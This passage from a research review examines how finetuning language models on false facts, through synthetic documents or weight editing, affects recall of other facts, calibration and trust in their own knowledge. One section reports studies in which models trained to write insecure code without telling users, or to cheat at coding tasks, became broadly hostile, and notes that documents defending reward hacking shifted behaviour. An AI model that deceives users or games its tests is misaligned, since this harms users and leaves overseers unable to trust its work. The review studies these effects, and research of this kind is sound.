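The second term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply both sets of probabilities favour the most likely tokens. With the penalty, recall of other known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts.

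| Training method | Accuracy on other known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Low-rank adapter (rank 64) | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary finetuning on known facts only | 95.8% | None supplied |

The adapter result matters for synthetic document finetuning, which usually uses adapters of this rank. In this experiment, the adapter preserved only 5.4 points more accuracy on known facts than ordinary finetuning, and other ways of limiting changes to the weights worked no better. Self-distillation preserved 12.8 points more than ordinary finetuning.

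Applying the penalty only to the 76 tokens to which the copy gave the highest probability at each position worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect. This suggests that the penalty helps by preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers, such as Italy above Greece for Milan.

Freezing the feed-forward layers and training only the attention layers also protected old facts, but only because the model hardly learned any new ones. This makes the method useful for changing a model's style or format, but not for implanting a fact. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the researchers had to restrict training further, to a single component of the attention layers.

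Accuracy fell more on facts that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had answered correctly only some of the time, from about 64% to 43% with ordinary finetuning and to 58% with self-distillation. Training only on well-known facts also lowered accuracy on the facts the model barely knew, from around 16% to under 5%, which was worse than when the training set included unknown facts.

Self-distillation and attention-only training also reduced the loss of factual accuracy when the model was trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and replies. Accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary finetuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. These figures come from only 229 questions, and ordinary finetuning left the model just 2.6 points below its starting accuracy.

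This study includes no test of self-distillation on facts that contradict the model's knowledge. Self-distillation could hinder training on such facts, because the saved copy would still give 350°F a high probability. The penalty would protect the model's other knowledge but also make 450°F harder to learn.

### Unfamiliar kinds of fact and similar wording

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* uses invented people throughout its main dataset, so the facts are false whether or not the model has already learned them. The researchers taught a model about some of these people through continued pretraining, then finetuned it on questions about their birth years, death years, degree subjects and universities. In each variant of the finetuning data, they replaced all the examples of one type of fact with examples about people the model had never encountered.

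Accuracy on that type of fact fell from 54% to 25% on average, even though the test questions were about people the model had learned about. Accuracy fell from about 20% to 16% on real-world questions, and by less than 2 points on the other three types of fact. The known and unknown facts were equally fictitious, so the novelty of the unknown facts must have caused these losses.

The distribution of the unknown facts mattered as much as their number. When the researchers left known examples of the same type in the training set, accuracy declined slowly until unknown facts made up most of that type. Without those examples, accuracy fell steeply even with few unknown facts. A corpus that gives only false answers to one type of question may be risky for the same reason, though the experiment didn't include contradicted facts.

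As the model learned unknown facts, it paid less attention to the person's name when producing an answer. Discouraging this shift during training reduced the damage. So did saving some known facts for the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. The same examples helped less when they were shuffled in with the rest. Saving known facts for the end also helped with types of fact that the final examples didn't include, which suggests that much of the lost knowledge was still in the model, but the model had become worse at retrieving it.

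The damage also spread to questions with similar wording. The researchers trained the model on 12 reasoning tasks, one at a time, using unknown people, and tested it on rewritten versions. In one task, the model had to say whether a person's birth year was odd.

| Test question | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same question | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 16.6% |
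| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9% |

The damage carried over to the question of whether the birth year is even, which has a different meaning from the original question but nearly all the same words. A paraphrase that shared few words with the original was damaged much less. Kaplan and colleagues found that damage depends on how similar the names are. The two results are compatible because Kaplan and colleagues varied the names and kept the question the same, while this experiment varied the question and used the same sort of names throughout.

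### Training only on what the model knows

If unknown facts cause the damage, developers could remove them from the training data. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tried this on 3,468 ordinary prompts and answers. They split each answer into single claims and had another model write five questions about each factual claim. The base model, Qwen3 4B, answered every question twice. The researchers counted a claim as known if at least two of the questions produced a matching answer and no more than two produced a contradictory one. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known, and the researchers rewrote the answers to leave out the others.

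When the finetuned model wrote biographies, an automated fact-checker found support for 56.2% of its claims, compared with 36.0% after ordinary finetuning. On a more varied set of subjects, the share rose from 76.6% to 84.2%. The improvement came more from learning when to refuse than from preserving recall. The model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4, and the total number of supported claims fell by half.

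In a more controlled test, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims in the training data while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals fixed. With 100% known claims, the fact-checker rated 51.8% of the claims in biographies as supported. This fell to 39.5% with half of the claims known and 39.1% with none. Nearly all of the drop occurred between 100% and 50%, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a steady decline. The answers also contained fewer claims when the known share was lower, and the researchers didn't control for this difference.

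The unknown claims in this test were not deliberately false, but another comparison in the same paper comes closer to testing the effect of false claims. One model was trained on answers that the base model had written, errors included, and another on such answers with the claims that Wikipedia didn't support removed. The model trained on the filtered answers produced a higher share of supported claims, at 37.8% rather than 34.0% for biographies and 79.2% rather than 73.0% for the varied subjects. Removing falsehoods seems to have helped, but the filter also shortened the answers and would have removed unknown claims along with false ones, because a model mostly invents claims about things it doesn't know.

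### Surprising words in unrelated answers

A model can also become less accurate because it repeats a newly learned word where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this priming in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. In one example, a model learned a fanciful text that ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. The model then continued a sentence about the colour of polluted water by writing that the water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion. It also used the word for sand and human skin, where it had previously assigned high probability to other answers.

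The researchers built a dataset called Outlandish, with 1,320 texts and 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. Each keyword appears in 110 texts, which range from plain true statements through exaggerations and falsehoods to randomly shuffled words. The researchers trained a separate copy of a model on each text, putting it in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of otherwise ordinary training data. They then measured how much more probable the keyword $w$ had become after unrelated openings $T$ on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is":

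$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid T)}{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid T)}\right]$$

A score of 100 means the keyword became 100 times more probable on average. A keyword that started at one in a million would still be rare, but Sun and colleagues confirmed that models with higher scores write the keyword more often.

The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was in its text before training. Priming usually followed if the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in 1,000, and there was little priming above that level. This pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It appeared after only three exposures to a text, even with 20 batches between them. A colour word spread mainly to other questions about colour and much less to questions about jobs or countries. The relation between surprise and priming was much weaker when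 the text was placed in the prompt instead of being used for training.

To test whether surprise causes priming, the researchers rewrote the four texts that primed most strongly for each keyword. They added "stepping stones", which are intermediate descriptions that make the keyword less surprising. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Simple paraphrases reduced priming less, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

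Sun and colleagues found their other remedy by accident while testing which weight changes mattered. Discarding the largest 8% of changes and keeping the rest reduced priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%. The model still retained the text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. Sun and colleagues can't explain why this works or why surprise leads to priming. A surprising text may require a larger change in probability, which then affects other contexts. Memorisation and priming did increase together during training in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

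Falsity matters here mainly because false statements tend to be surprising. If so, surprising truths should also cause priming, while falsehoods the model already finds plausible should not. The main analysis pools all the texts, so it doesn't compare true and false statements that were equally surprising. Documents written from a universe context may act partly as stepping stones, since they explain why a false claim makes sense. These explanations evidently don't prevent all stray mentions, because Slocum and colleagues' model brought up the drug Relyvrio in unrelated career advice.

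The problem may last longer when the false facts conflict with existing knowledge. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, which also uses Outlandish, reports that facts conflicting with common knowledge persisted in models for tens of thousands of training steps. Facts persisted longest when the texts fell between agreement with world knowledge and complete randomness.

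### Imitating an unreliable speaker

Interference and priming should mostly affect answers that resemble the training text. If a model instead learns to imitate an unreliable speaker, it could become less accurate about everything, even though its stored facts are intact.

Joshi and colleagues call their version of this idea the persona hypothesis. If truthful sources share features, a model can represent them as a single persona and apply that persona to subjects on which the model has never seen a particular source. Finetuning might then change which persona the model uses without teaching it many new facts.

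Besides their experiments with invented arithmetic, Joshi and colleagues finetuned language models on truthful answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. After a small number of examples, the models also became more truthful on categories of question that the training had left out. Joshi and colleagues argue that the models would need more examples if they had to learn a truthful persona from scratch. They also finetuned models on untruthful answers to the same questions. By the same reasoning, this should lead a model to give wrong answers on subjects that the training never mentioned. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of falsity well, because only the truth of the answers changes.

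Training on wrong advice or flawed work can have even broader effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, and what the reply implied about the speaker seems to have mattered. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found a similar effect from training on incorrect advice in fields such as health and car maintenance, and linked it to features in the model's activations that correspond to badly behaved characters. Jose and Stastny (2026) found that models that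 learned to cheat at coding problems also began to behave badly in other ways.

The controls in these studies make it likely that the models behaved harmfully because the answers they were trained on were wrong. But harmful behaviour was the main outcome measured, and a model can become hostile without forgetting facts. The studies are therefore better evidence that narrow training can change a model's persona than that this change damages factual recall.

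### False documents compared with false answers

If the persona account is right, the form of the training text should matter. A model trained to give false answers in a chat is learning how the assistant behaves. A newspaper article or textbook chapter about 450°F ovens comes from someone else, so a model could learn the claim from it without learning that the assistant is unreliable. A plausible falsehood may also give the model little reason to infer that the speaker is unreliable.

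The post *what happens when you train models on false facts* tested whether training on synthetic documents causes broad damage. Its author finetuned Llama 3 models on three sets of these documents, then applied a truth probe to 40 simple statements, such as that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. The table gives the average probability of truth that the probe assigned in the 8-billion-parameter model.

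| Training data | True statements | False statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| 40,000 documents with false cake advice | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 60,000 documents on a false dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| 80,000 documents on mathematics that varies by place | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Factually neutral dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Truthful assistant conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
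| Ordinary mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The differences are those reported in the post, and a few don't exactly match the rounded averages. The author concludes that false facts in particular make true and false statements harder to tell apart, and refitting the probe after finetuning didn't remove the effect. But finetuning on ordinary mathematics problems reduced the difference more than finetuning on the false cake advice did. The damage also increased with the number of false documents, so the amount of training could explain some of it. The post doesn't include the most informative control, an equally large set of synthetic documents about true facts.

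Training on false facts changed the probabilities the model assigned to related statements, even when it had been very confident about them. Probabilities rose most for statements that had started near 0 and fell most for those that had started near 1. Part of this is unavoidable, because a probability near 0 has little room to fall, but unrelated control statements showed no such trend.

Other comparisons of documents and conversations are indirect. Slocum and colleagues found that both could implant a fact equally well, but this doesn't show whether they do equal damage to the recall of other facts. In the ICML study of political and ethical views, conversations had broader effects than documents, but the two experiments covered different subjects. Documents can change behaviour when they describe how models act, as Jose and Stastny's documents defending reward hacking did.

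A direct test would be to train one model on false facts written as documents and another on the same facts written as the assistant's own answers, with matching true versions of both as controls, and then measure recall of facts that this training didn't cover. If the damage comes mostly from imitation, the false answers should harm recall across many subjects, and the false documents should do much less harm. If it comes mostly from interference, both should cause similar losses, mostly on facts that resemble the changed ones.

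## What happens to confidence and calibration

False answers do less harm when the model gives them with low confidence, because users can then check or ignore them. A model's confidence in a learned falsehood depends largely on whether its training text also contained the true version.

### Calibrated to the corpus but not to the world

Suppose a corpus covers 100 facts, and researchers have falsified 10 of them everywhere they appear. After training, the model is 0.95 confident in every answer and reproduces the corpus 95% of the time, for both true and falsified facts. When it departs from the corpus on a falsified fact, it gives a different wrong answer.

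| Facts | Number | Confidence | Accuracy against the corpus | Accuracy against the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Falsified | 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.855 |

Every answer falls into the same bin, so the expected calibration error is the difference between confidence and accuracy. This error is 0 when answers are scored against the corpus but 0.095 (0.95 − 0.855) when they are scored against real-world facts, and all of it comes from the 10 falsified facts.

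An error of 0.095 looks like slight overconfidence about everything. Lowering every confidence to 0.855 would bring the overall error to 0, but the model would then be underconfident about the 90 true facts and still very overconfident about the 10 false ones. The correction raises the total error from 0.095 to 0.171 when the error is computed separately for each group and weighted by group size. Ignoring answers below a confidence threshold doesn't help either, because the model is equally confident about all 100 facts.

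### When the corpus contains both versions

If the corpus instead gives the true and false versions of those 10 facts equally often, a model that matches frequencies gives each version a probability of 0.5. If it chooses between them at random, it is right about half the time, so it is calibrated to both the corpus and the world. Its low confidence also identifies the 10 affected facts. Pham and colleagues' model came close to this after training on conflicting biographies.

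The match between confidence and accuracy depends on true and false mentions being evenly split. If 70% of the mentions are false, the model's preferred answer has a confidence of 0.7 and is always wrong, while if 70% are true, it has the same confidence and is always right. Low confidence can therefore show that the corpus contains conflicting versions, but not which one is true. Synthetic documents are designed to be consistent with each other, so any remaining uncertainty would have to come from the true version in the pretraining text.

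Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, looked for this kind of uncertainty about real facts. They collected 2,495 questions about facts that had changed more than once in Wikidata, a public database, and 694 about points that editors of controversial Wikipedia articles had changed back and forth. For comparison, they added 2,500 questions about facts with no recorded changes. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped the answers by meaning, and computed the semantic entropy:

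$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log p(g_v \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $V$ is the number of groups, and $p(g_v \mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $v$. A higher value should mean more uncertainty. The table gives the averages for three models with about 7 billion parameters each.

| Model | Unchanged facts | Changing facts | Disputed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
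| Llama 2 | 17.71 | 17.35 | 18.97 |
| Mistral | 11.49 | 11.74 | 12.42 |
| Qwen2 | 10.43 | 11.09 | 10.40 |

The paper's abstract reports greater internal conflict for changing and disputed facts, but the differences are small and inconsistent. Llama 2 was slightly less uncertain about changing facts than about unchanged ones, and Qwen2 was no more uncertain about disputed facts. Answer length also affects the measure, because long answers have lower probabilities than short ones, which raises the entropy. The models answered only 7 to 13% of the questions about unchanged and changing facts correctly, so much of their uncertainty probably came from not knowing the answers.

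Marjanović and colleagues found that semantic entropy tracked neither the number of edits nor the popularity of the subject. In the keynote *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025), one of those colleagues, repeats the call for better measures of conflict within a model's weights. The biography experiment is stronger evidence that conflicting text lowers confidence, because its researchers controlled which versions the model read.

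### Why calibrated models hallucinate

A model can also state falsehoods when its corpus contains no errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule can predict. In their example, someone called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model whose corpus doesn't mention this lunch cannot work out whether it took place.

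The proof uses the Good–Turing estimate from statistics. In a sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the documents in a corpus contain a fact that appears nowhere else, about 20% of future documents will contain facts that aren't in the corpus. A calibrated model must therefore assign roughly 20% of its probability to statements that aren't in the corpus. The training data doesn't show which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

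For at least 99% of possible training sets, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents and $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$. With a million documents, an $\widehat{MF}$ of 0.20, perfect calibration and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, at least 19% of what the model generates must be false.

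In the unusual sense used here, a model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability appear, on average, with that probability in the kind of text it was trained on. Expected calibration error instead depends on how often answers are right.

The theorem describes an idealised model that writes without a prompt, after training on independent documents from an unchanging world. Each document contains at most one fact, and all the facts are true. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear more than once, such as the titles of published books, or facts that follow rules, such as sums. Models still get these wrong for other reasons, such as limited capacity.

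In controlled simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once, as predicted. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved hallucination in some cases but made calibration worse. Giving false examples the same extra weight would presumably make a model more confident in them.

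### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues extended the theory to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They relate writing true statements to a classification task, in which one has to separate valid statements from errors in an even mixture of the two. Without prompts, their result is

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

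Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\mathcal{V}$ and $\mathcal{E}$ are the sets of valid and erroneous statements. The term $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the error rate of a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If the model can't tell a person's birthday from the other 364 dates, this classifier makes many errors, and the model must produce false birthdays. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. Pretraining tends to keep it small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by rescaling the probabilities above the threshold.

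This doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, although it isn't calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training could move models towards this behaviour, but that common tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", whereas a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average.

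They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ then gains from answering only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which is the same as $p > t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

### Why a repeated falsehood is a separate problem

Both theorems assume that the training text is true. For simplicity, Kalai and Vempala define a fact as any statement with a non-zero probability in the training distribution, so a false oven temperature in the corpus would count as a fact. Kalai and colleagues expect errors copied from the training text to push the error rate above their bound, but they don't analyse these errors formally.

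The bounds also don't change when researchers consistently replace one name with another. If "Paris" becomes "Tokyo" everywhere, every fact appears as often as before, so the number of facts that appear only once stays the same. A model trained on the altered corpus isn't guessing when it answers "Tokyo", because its training text strongly supports that answer.

This is why rewarding models for admitting uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. A model with 0.95 confidence that the oven should be at 450°F would answer under the 0.9 threshold, since its average score at that confidence would be 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5 points. If the answer key gives 350°F, the model loses 9 points every time it answers 450°F. Kalai and colleagues note that later training reduces some copied errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but someone has to notice that a new claim is false before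 later training can correct it.

A model may also give a wrong answer when it has the relevant knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models from four companies descriptions that fitted two similar scientists except for one decisive fact, and asked which scientist each one described. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and many errors came from models that answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly. Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations so frequent in pretraining text that they outweigh the details of the prompt. A falsehood that appears in thousands of documents could become such an association, so a confident false answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the true fact.

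### What truth-probe readings suggest

Few studies directly measure calibration error after implanting false facts. For synthetic document finetuning, the closest evidence comes from the probe experiments in *what happens when you train models on false facts*. Training on false documents narrowed the gap between the probe's readings for true and false statements, but training on mathematics problems narrowed it about as much, so a change of subject matter may explain much of the effect. The 40 test statements are also too few for fine comparisons. If half of them were true, a drop from 1 to 0 in the reading for one true statement would lower the average for true statements by 0.05, as much as the difference between the results for the cake and dwarf-planet documents.

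In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap narrowed because readings for true statements fell. In the 3-billion-parameter model, readings for true statements hardly changed, but those for false statements rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. These changes don't show that the larger model became less sure of truths or the smaller one less sure that falsehoods were false, because a probe reading is not the model's own confidence in an answer. A true statement whose reading falls from 0.90 to 0.70 is still on the true side of the probe, and the model may answer questions about it exactly as before.

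Among statements related to the implanted claims, the readings that started out most extreme moved furthest towards the middle. The rank correlation between the starting reading and the change averaged −0.67 for statements that an implanted claim should make more likely, and −0.39 for their negations. The author concludes that high confidence doesn't make a belief stable.

Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Suppose the probe's readings have an average of 0.5 and the same spread before and after training, and the before and after readings have a correlation of 0.8. A statement that starts at 0.95 will then end at about 0.86 on average, even if the training taught the model nothing about it. The probe always gives the same reading for the same model and statement, so the random variation would have to come from the finetuning, which can shift activations for reasons unrelated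 to the implanted claim.

Average changes in the 8-billion-parameter model help distinguish the two explanations, because regression to the mean pulls individual readings towards the average without moving the average.

| Implanted claim | Statements it makes more likely: start | Change | Their negations: start | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False cake advice | 0.47 | −0.02 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| A false dwarf planet | 0.68 | −0.06 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
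| Mathematics that varies by place | 0.44 | +0.16 | 0.54 | −0.26 |

For the mathematics claim, both averages moved substantially in the direction the claim implies, which regression to the mean can't explain. For the other two claims, the averages barely moved, and the statements that should have become more likely became slightly less likely. If low readings rose and high ones fell in those experiments, regression to the mean would naturally explain it.

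The strongest evidence against regression is that unrelated control statements showed no systematic trend under the same training and probe. This is a good control only if enough of those statements started near 0 or 1. The post's one example, that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins, is obscure enough that a model might well be unsure of it. The simple true statements were also unrelated to the implanted claims, but they started with high readings and did move towards the middle in the larger model. Regression therefore remains a plausible explanation for part of the finding. Measuring the same related statements after training on neutral text would be a better test.

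### Calibration error after weight editing

There is more direct evidence on weight editing. In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration of ten models before and after editing facts, such as changing Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria. They counted the true answer as correct before an edit and the false answer as correct after it. They also computed a signed calibration error, which is negative when a model is underconfident. The table shows results for the ROME editing method on reworded prompts, in models without instruction tuning.

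| Model | Calibration error before | After | Signed error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.057 | 0.106 | −0.032 | −0.104 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.127 | 0.143 | −0.123 | −0.143 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.038 | 0.157 | −0.031 | −0.157 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.052 | 0.049 | −0.015 | −0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.076 | 0.143 | +0.076 | −0.143 |

Editing made the models less confident than their success rate justified. In Llama 3 8B, 69.0% of the reworded prompts produced the false answer, but average confidence was only about 55%. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that editing methods are designed only to make the new answer the most probable one, not to raise its probability further. The comparison with the unedited models is imperfect because they were right much less often. Qwen2.5 7B gave none of the expected answers before editing, so its earlier figures are a poor baseline.

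With the original wording, calibration mostly improved. The calibration error of Llama 3 8B fell from 0.141 to 0.048, and the model gave the false answer 98.6% of the time with an average confidence of about 0.94. Because the false answer was now scored as correct, the low error means the model was well calibrated to the altered facts. Scored against the true facts, the same answers would have a calibration error of at least 0.92.

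These figures concern the edited facts. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) measured calibration error as part of general capability checks after 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, a test of academic subjects. The LoRA rows show ordinary finetuning with low-rank adapters at two strengths.

| Change to the model | MMLU accuracy | Calibration error |
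|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 0.296 |
| Random noise of matched size | 62.5% | 0.313 |
| LoRA, gentle settings | 62.8% | 0.299 |
| LoRA, aggressive settings | 61.0% | 0.266 |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 0.311 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5% | 0.273 |

Gentle LoRA and MEMIT hardly changed the calibration error. AlphaEdit left the model almost guessing, yet the damaged model had a lower calibration error than the original. A model that is usually wrong can still have a low calibration error if its confidence falls along with its accuracy. When the edits were applied in a different order, AlphaEdit's calibration error was above 0.40, so the low figure was also partly due to chance.

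Confidence can also become a worse guide to which choices are right while calibration error stays stable. Anand gave the models questions about unedited facts, along with documents that sometimes contradicted their learned answers, and ranked their choices between the learned answer and the document's by confidence. Editing raised the error rate in the most confident quarter of choices from 21.7% to 34.2%. Anand also computed the average error rate as progressively less confident choices were included. Gentle LoRA increased this average by 0.107, compared with 0.005 for random noise, even though MMLU accuracy and calibration error barely changed. The edits inserted false facts, but the experiment had no matching set of true edits, so it can't show that falsity caused the damage.

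### Overconfidence after instruction tuning

Most models that people use have been through instruction tuning, which affects confidence even when nobody implants a false fact. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. The average calibration error was about 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the tuned ones. Adding the chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns, raised the error to 0.22, although accuracy improved slightly at each step.

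Instruction tuning and weight editing can push confidence in opposite directions. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, Hasegawa and colleagues measured a signed error of +0.104 on reworded prompts before editing and +0.030 after editing with ROME. The edited model looked better calibrated because underconfidence from the edit offset some of the existing overconfidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn or in the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. They tested all four options for each question, so the assistant's answer was often one the model would not have chosen. The effect varied between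 models, and in Llama 3.1 70B it was only about 2 points when the model stated its confidence as a percentage or in words.

Moving the model's answer to the user's turn reduced the average calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 without retraining. This bias may help explain why Slocum and colleagues' models gave up more false beliefs when the prompt attributed a text to another model. It also complicates any test that asks a finetuned model how sure it is of its own answer of 450°F, because the model would have some of that confidence in any answer it gave. Researchers can reduce this problem by putting the answer in the user's turn and asking the original model the same question.

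## Whether the model still trusts what it knows

A language model's trust in its own knowledge can mean any of three abilities: telling real things from invented ones, keeping a learned answer when the prompt contradicts it, or recognising when it doesn't know something. Training on false facts can affect any one of these abilities without affecting the others, and most experiments measure only one.

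### Real things and invented ones

Sutradhar and Roger used their real-or-fictional question to check whether training on false facts changes what a model takes to be real. They borrowed it from *Grafting* (Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a study of transferring beliefs between versions of a model. For each entity $e$, they compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

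The researchers averaged this over three wordings of the question and three system prompts. They paired each fictional entity with a real one of the same kind, such as Hogwarts with Eton College, or the Ondari River, which they made up, with the Irrawaddy. Separation is the average for the 24 real entities minus the average for the 24 fictional ones, so a perfect model scores 1.

| Fictional entities | Model | $p(e)$, real | $p(e)$, fictional | Separation |
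|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Invented | SDF on one fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Invented | Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |
| Famous | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous | SDF on one fact | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Famous | Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.994 | 0.009 | 0.985 |

The figures for ordinary SDF are averages over 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. These models became much more willing to accept invented entities, but they didn't come to doubt real ones. Their judgments of famous fiction changed fairly little, probably because pretraining text often describes places like Hogwarts as fictional. The model has read nothing about an invented place like the Ondari River, so it has to judge an unfamiliar name.

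In the set with famous fiction, confidence in real entities fell slightly, from 0.994 to 0.988. If the training had simply made the word "real" more probable in this prompt, that confidence should have risen in both sets.

It is less clear that falsity caused the change. Synthetic documents present people, places and studies that the model has never read about as real. Accurate documents about obscure rivers would also present unfamiliar things as real, but Sutradhar and Roger report no comparison with models trained on such documents. The average of 0.343 could mean either that the models accepted about a third of the invented names outright or that they became unsure about all of them.

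Prompt-conditioned SDF did less damage, although it covered more than a thousand false facts. This may be because the test prompts lack the tag, because the training data also included true facts and ordinary requests, or both. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Standard benchmarks did not detect the change. Both kinds of trained model scored within noise of the original on academic questions, advanced science questions and school mathematics.

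### When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

A model that reliably names Warsaw as the capital of Poland can still answer "London" if the question follows a statement that London is the capital. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave prompts of this kind to 31 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. On average, the models gave the capital they had memorised only 30% of the time. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, both for capitals and for five other kinds of fact.

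The smaller models in the study could not name the author of any book in the test, even when the prompt didn't contradict the right answer, so their answers to false prompts don't show that the prompt overrode something they had learned. Capitals and official languages are a fairer test, because most of the models could recall them well.

Models are also less likely to follow a text that contradicts a fact they have learned firmly. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) examines cases in which something has already brought up the model's own answer, such as the model stating it before reading the contradiction. In these cases, a Llama model followed the contradicting text 84.6% of the time for the facts it was least certain of, and 53.8% of the time for those it was most certain of. Across five models, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a subject's popularity lowered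 the odds of following the text by 31 to 40%.

Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar effect of popularity in 17 of their 31 models, but not in Qwen3-32B, the largest. They suggest that a model trained on 36 trillion tokens may have learned enough about even rarely mentioned countries that popularity makes no difference. Their measure of popularity may also match the model's training data poorly, since that data isn't public.

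Slocum and colleagues found that a detailed search result moved their finetuned models a long way back towards the truth, although by this logic a falsehood learned from 40,000 documents should resist contradiction about as well as a well-known truth. The form of the contradiction may explain this. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced their one-sentence contradictions with fluent passages of about 120 tokens, the answer in the prompt became more probable in all 31 models.

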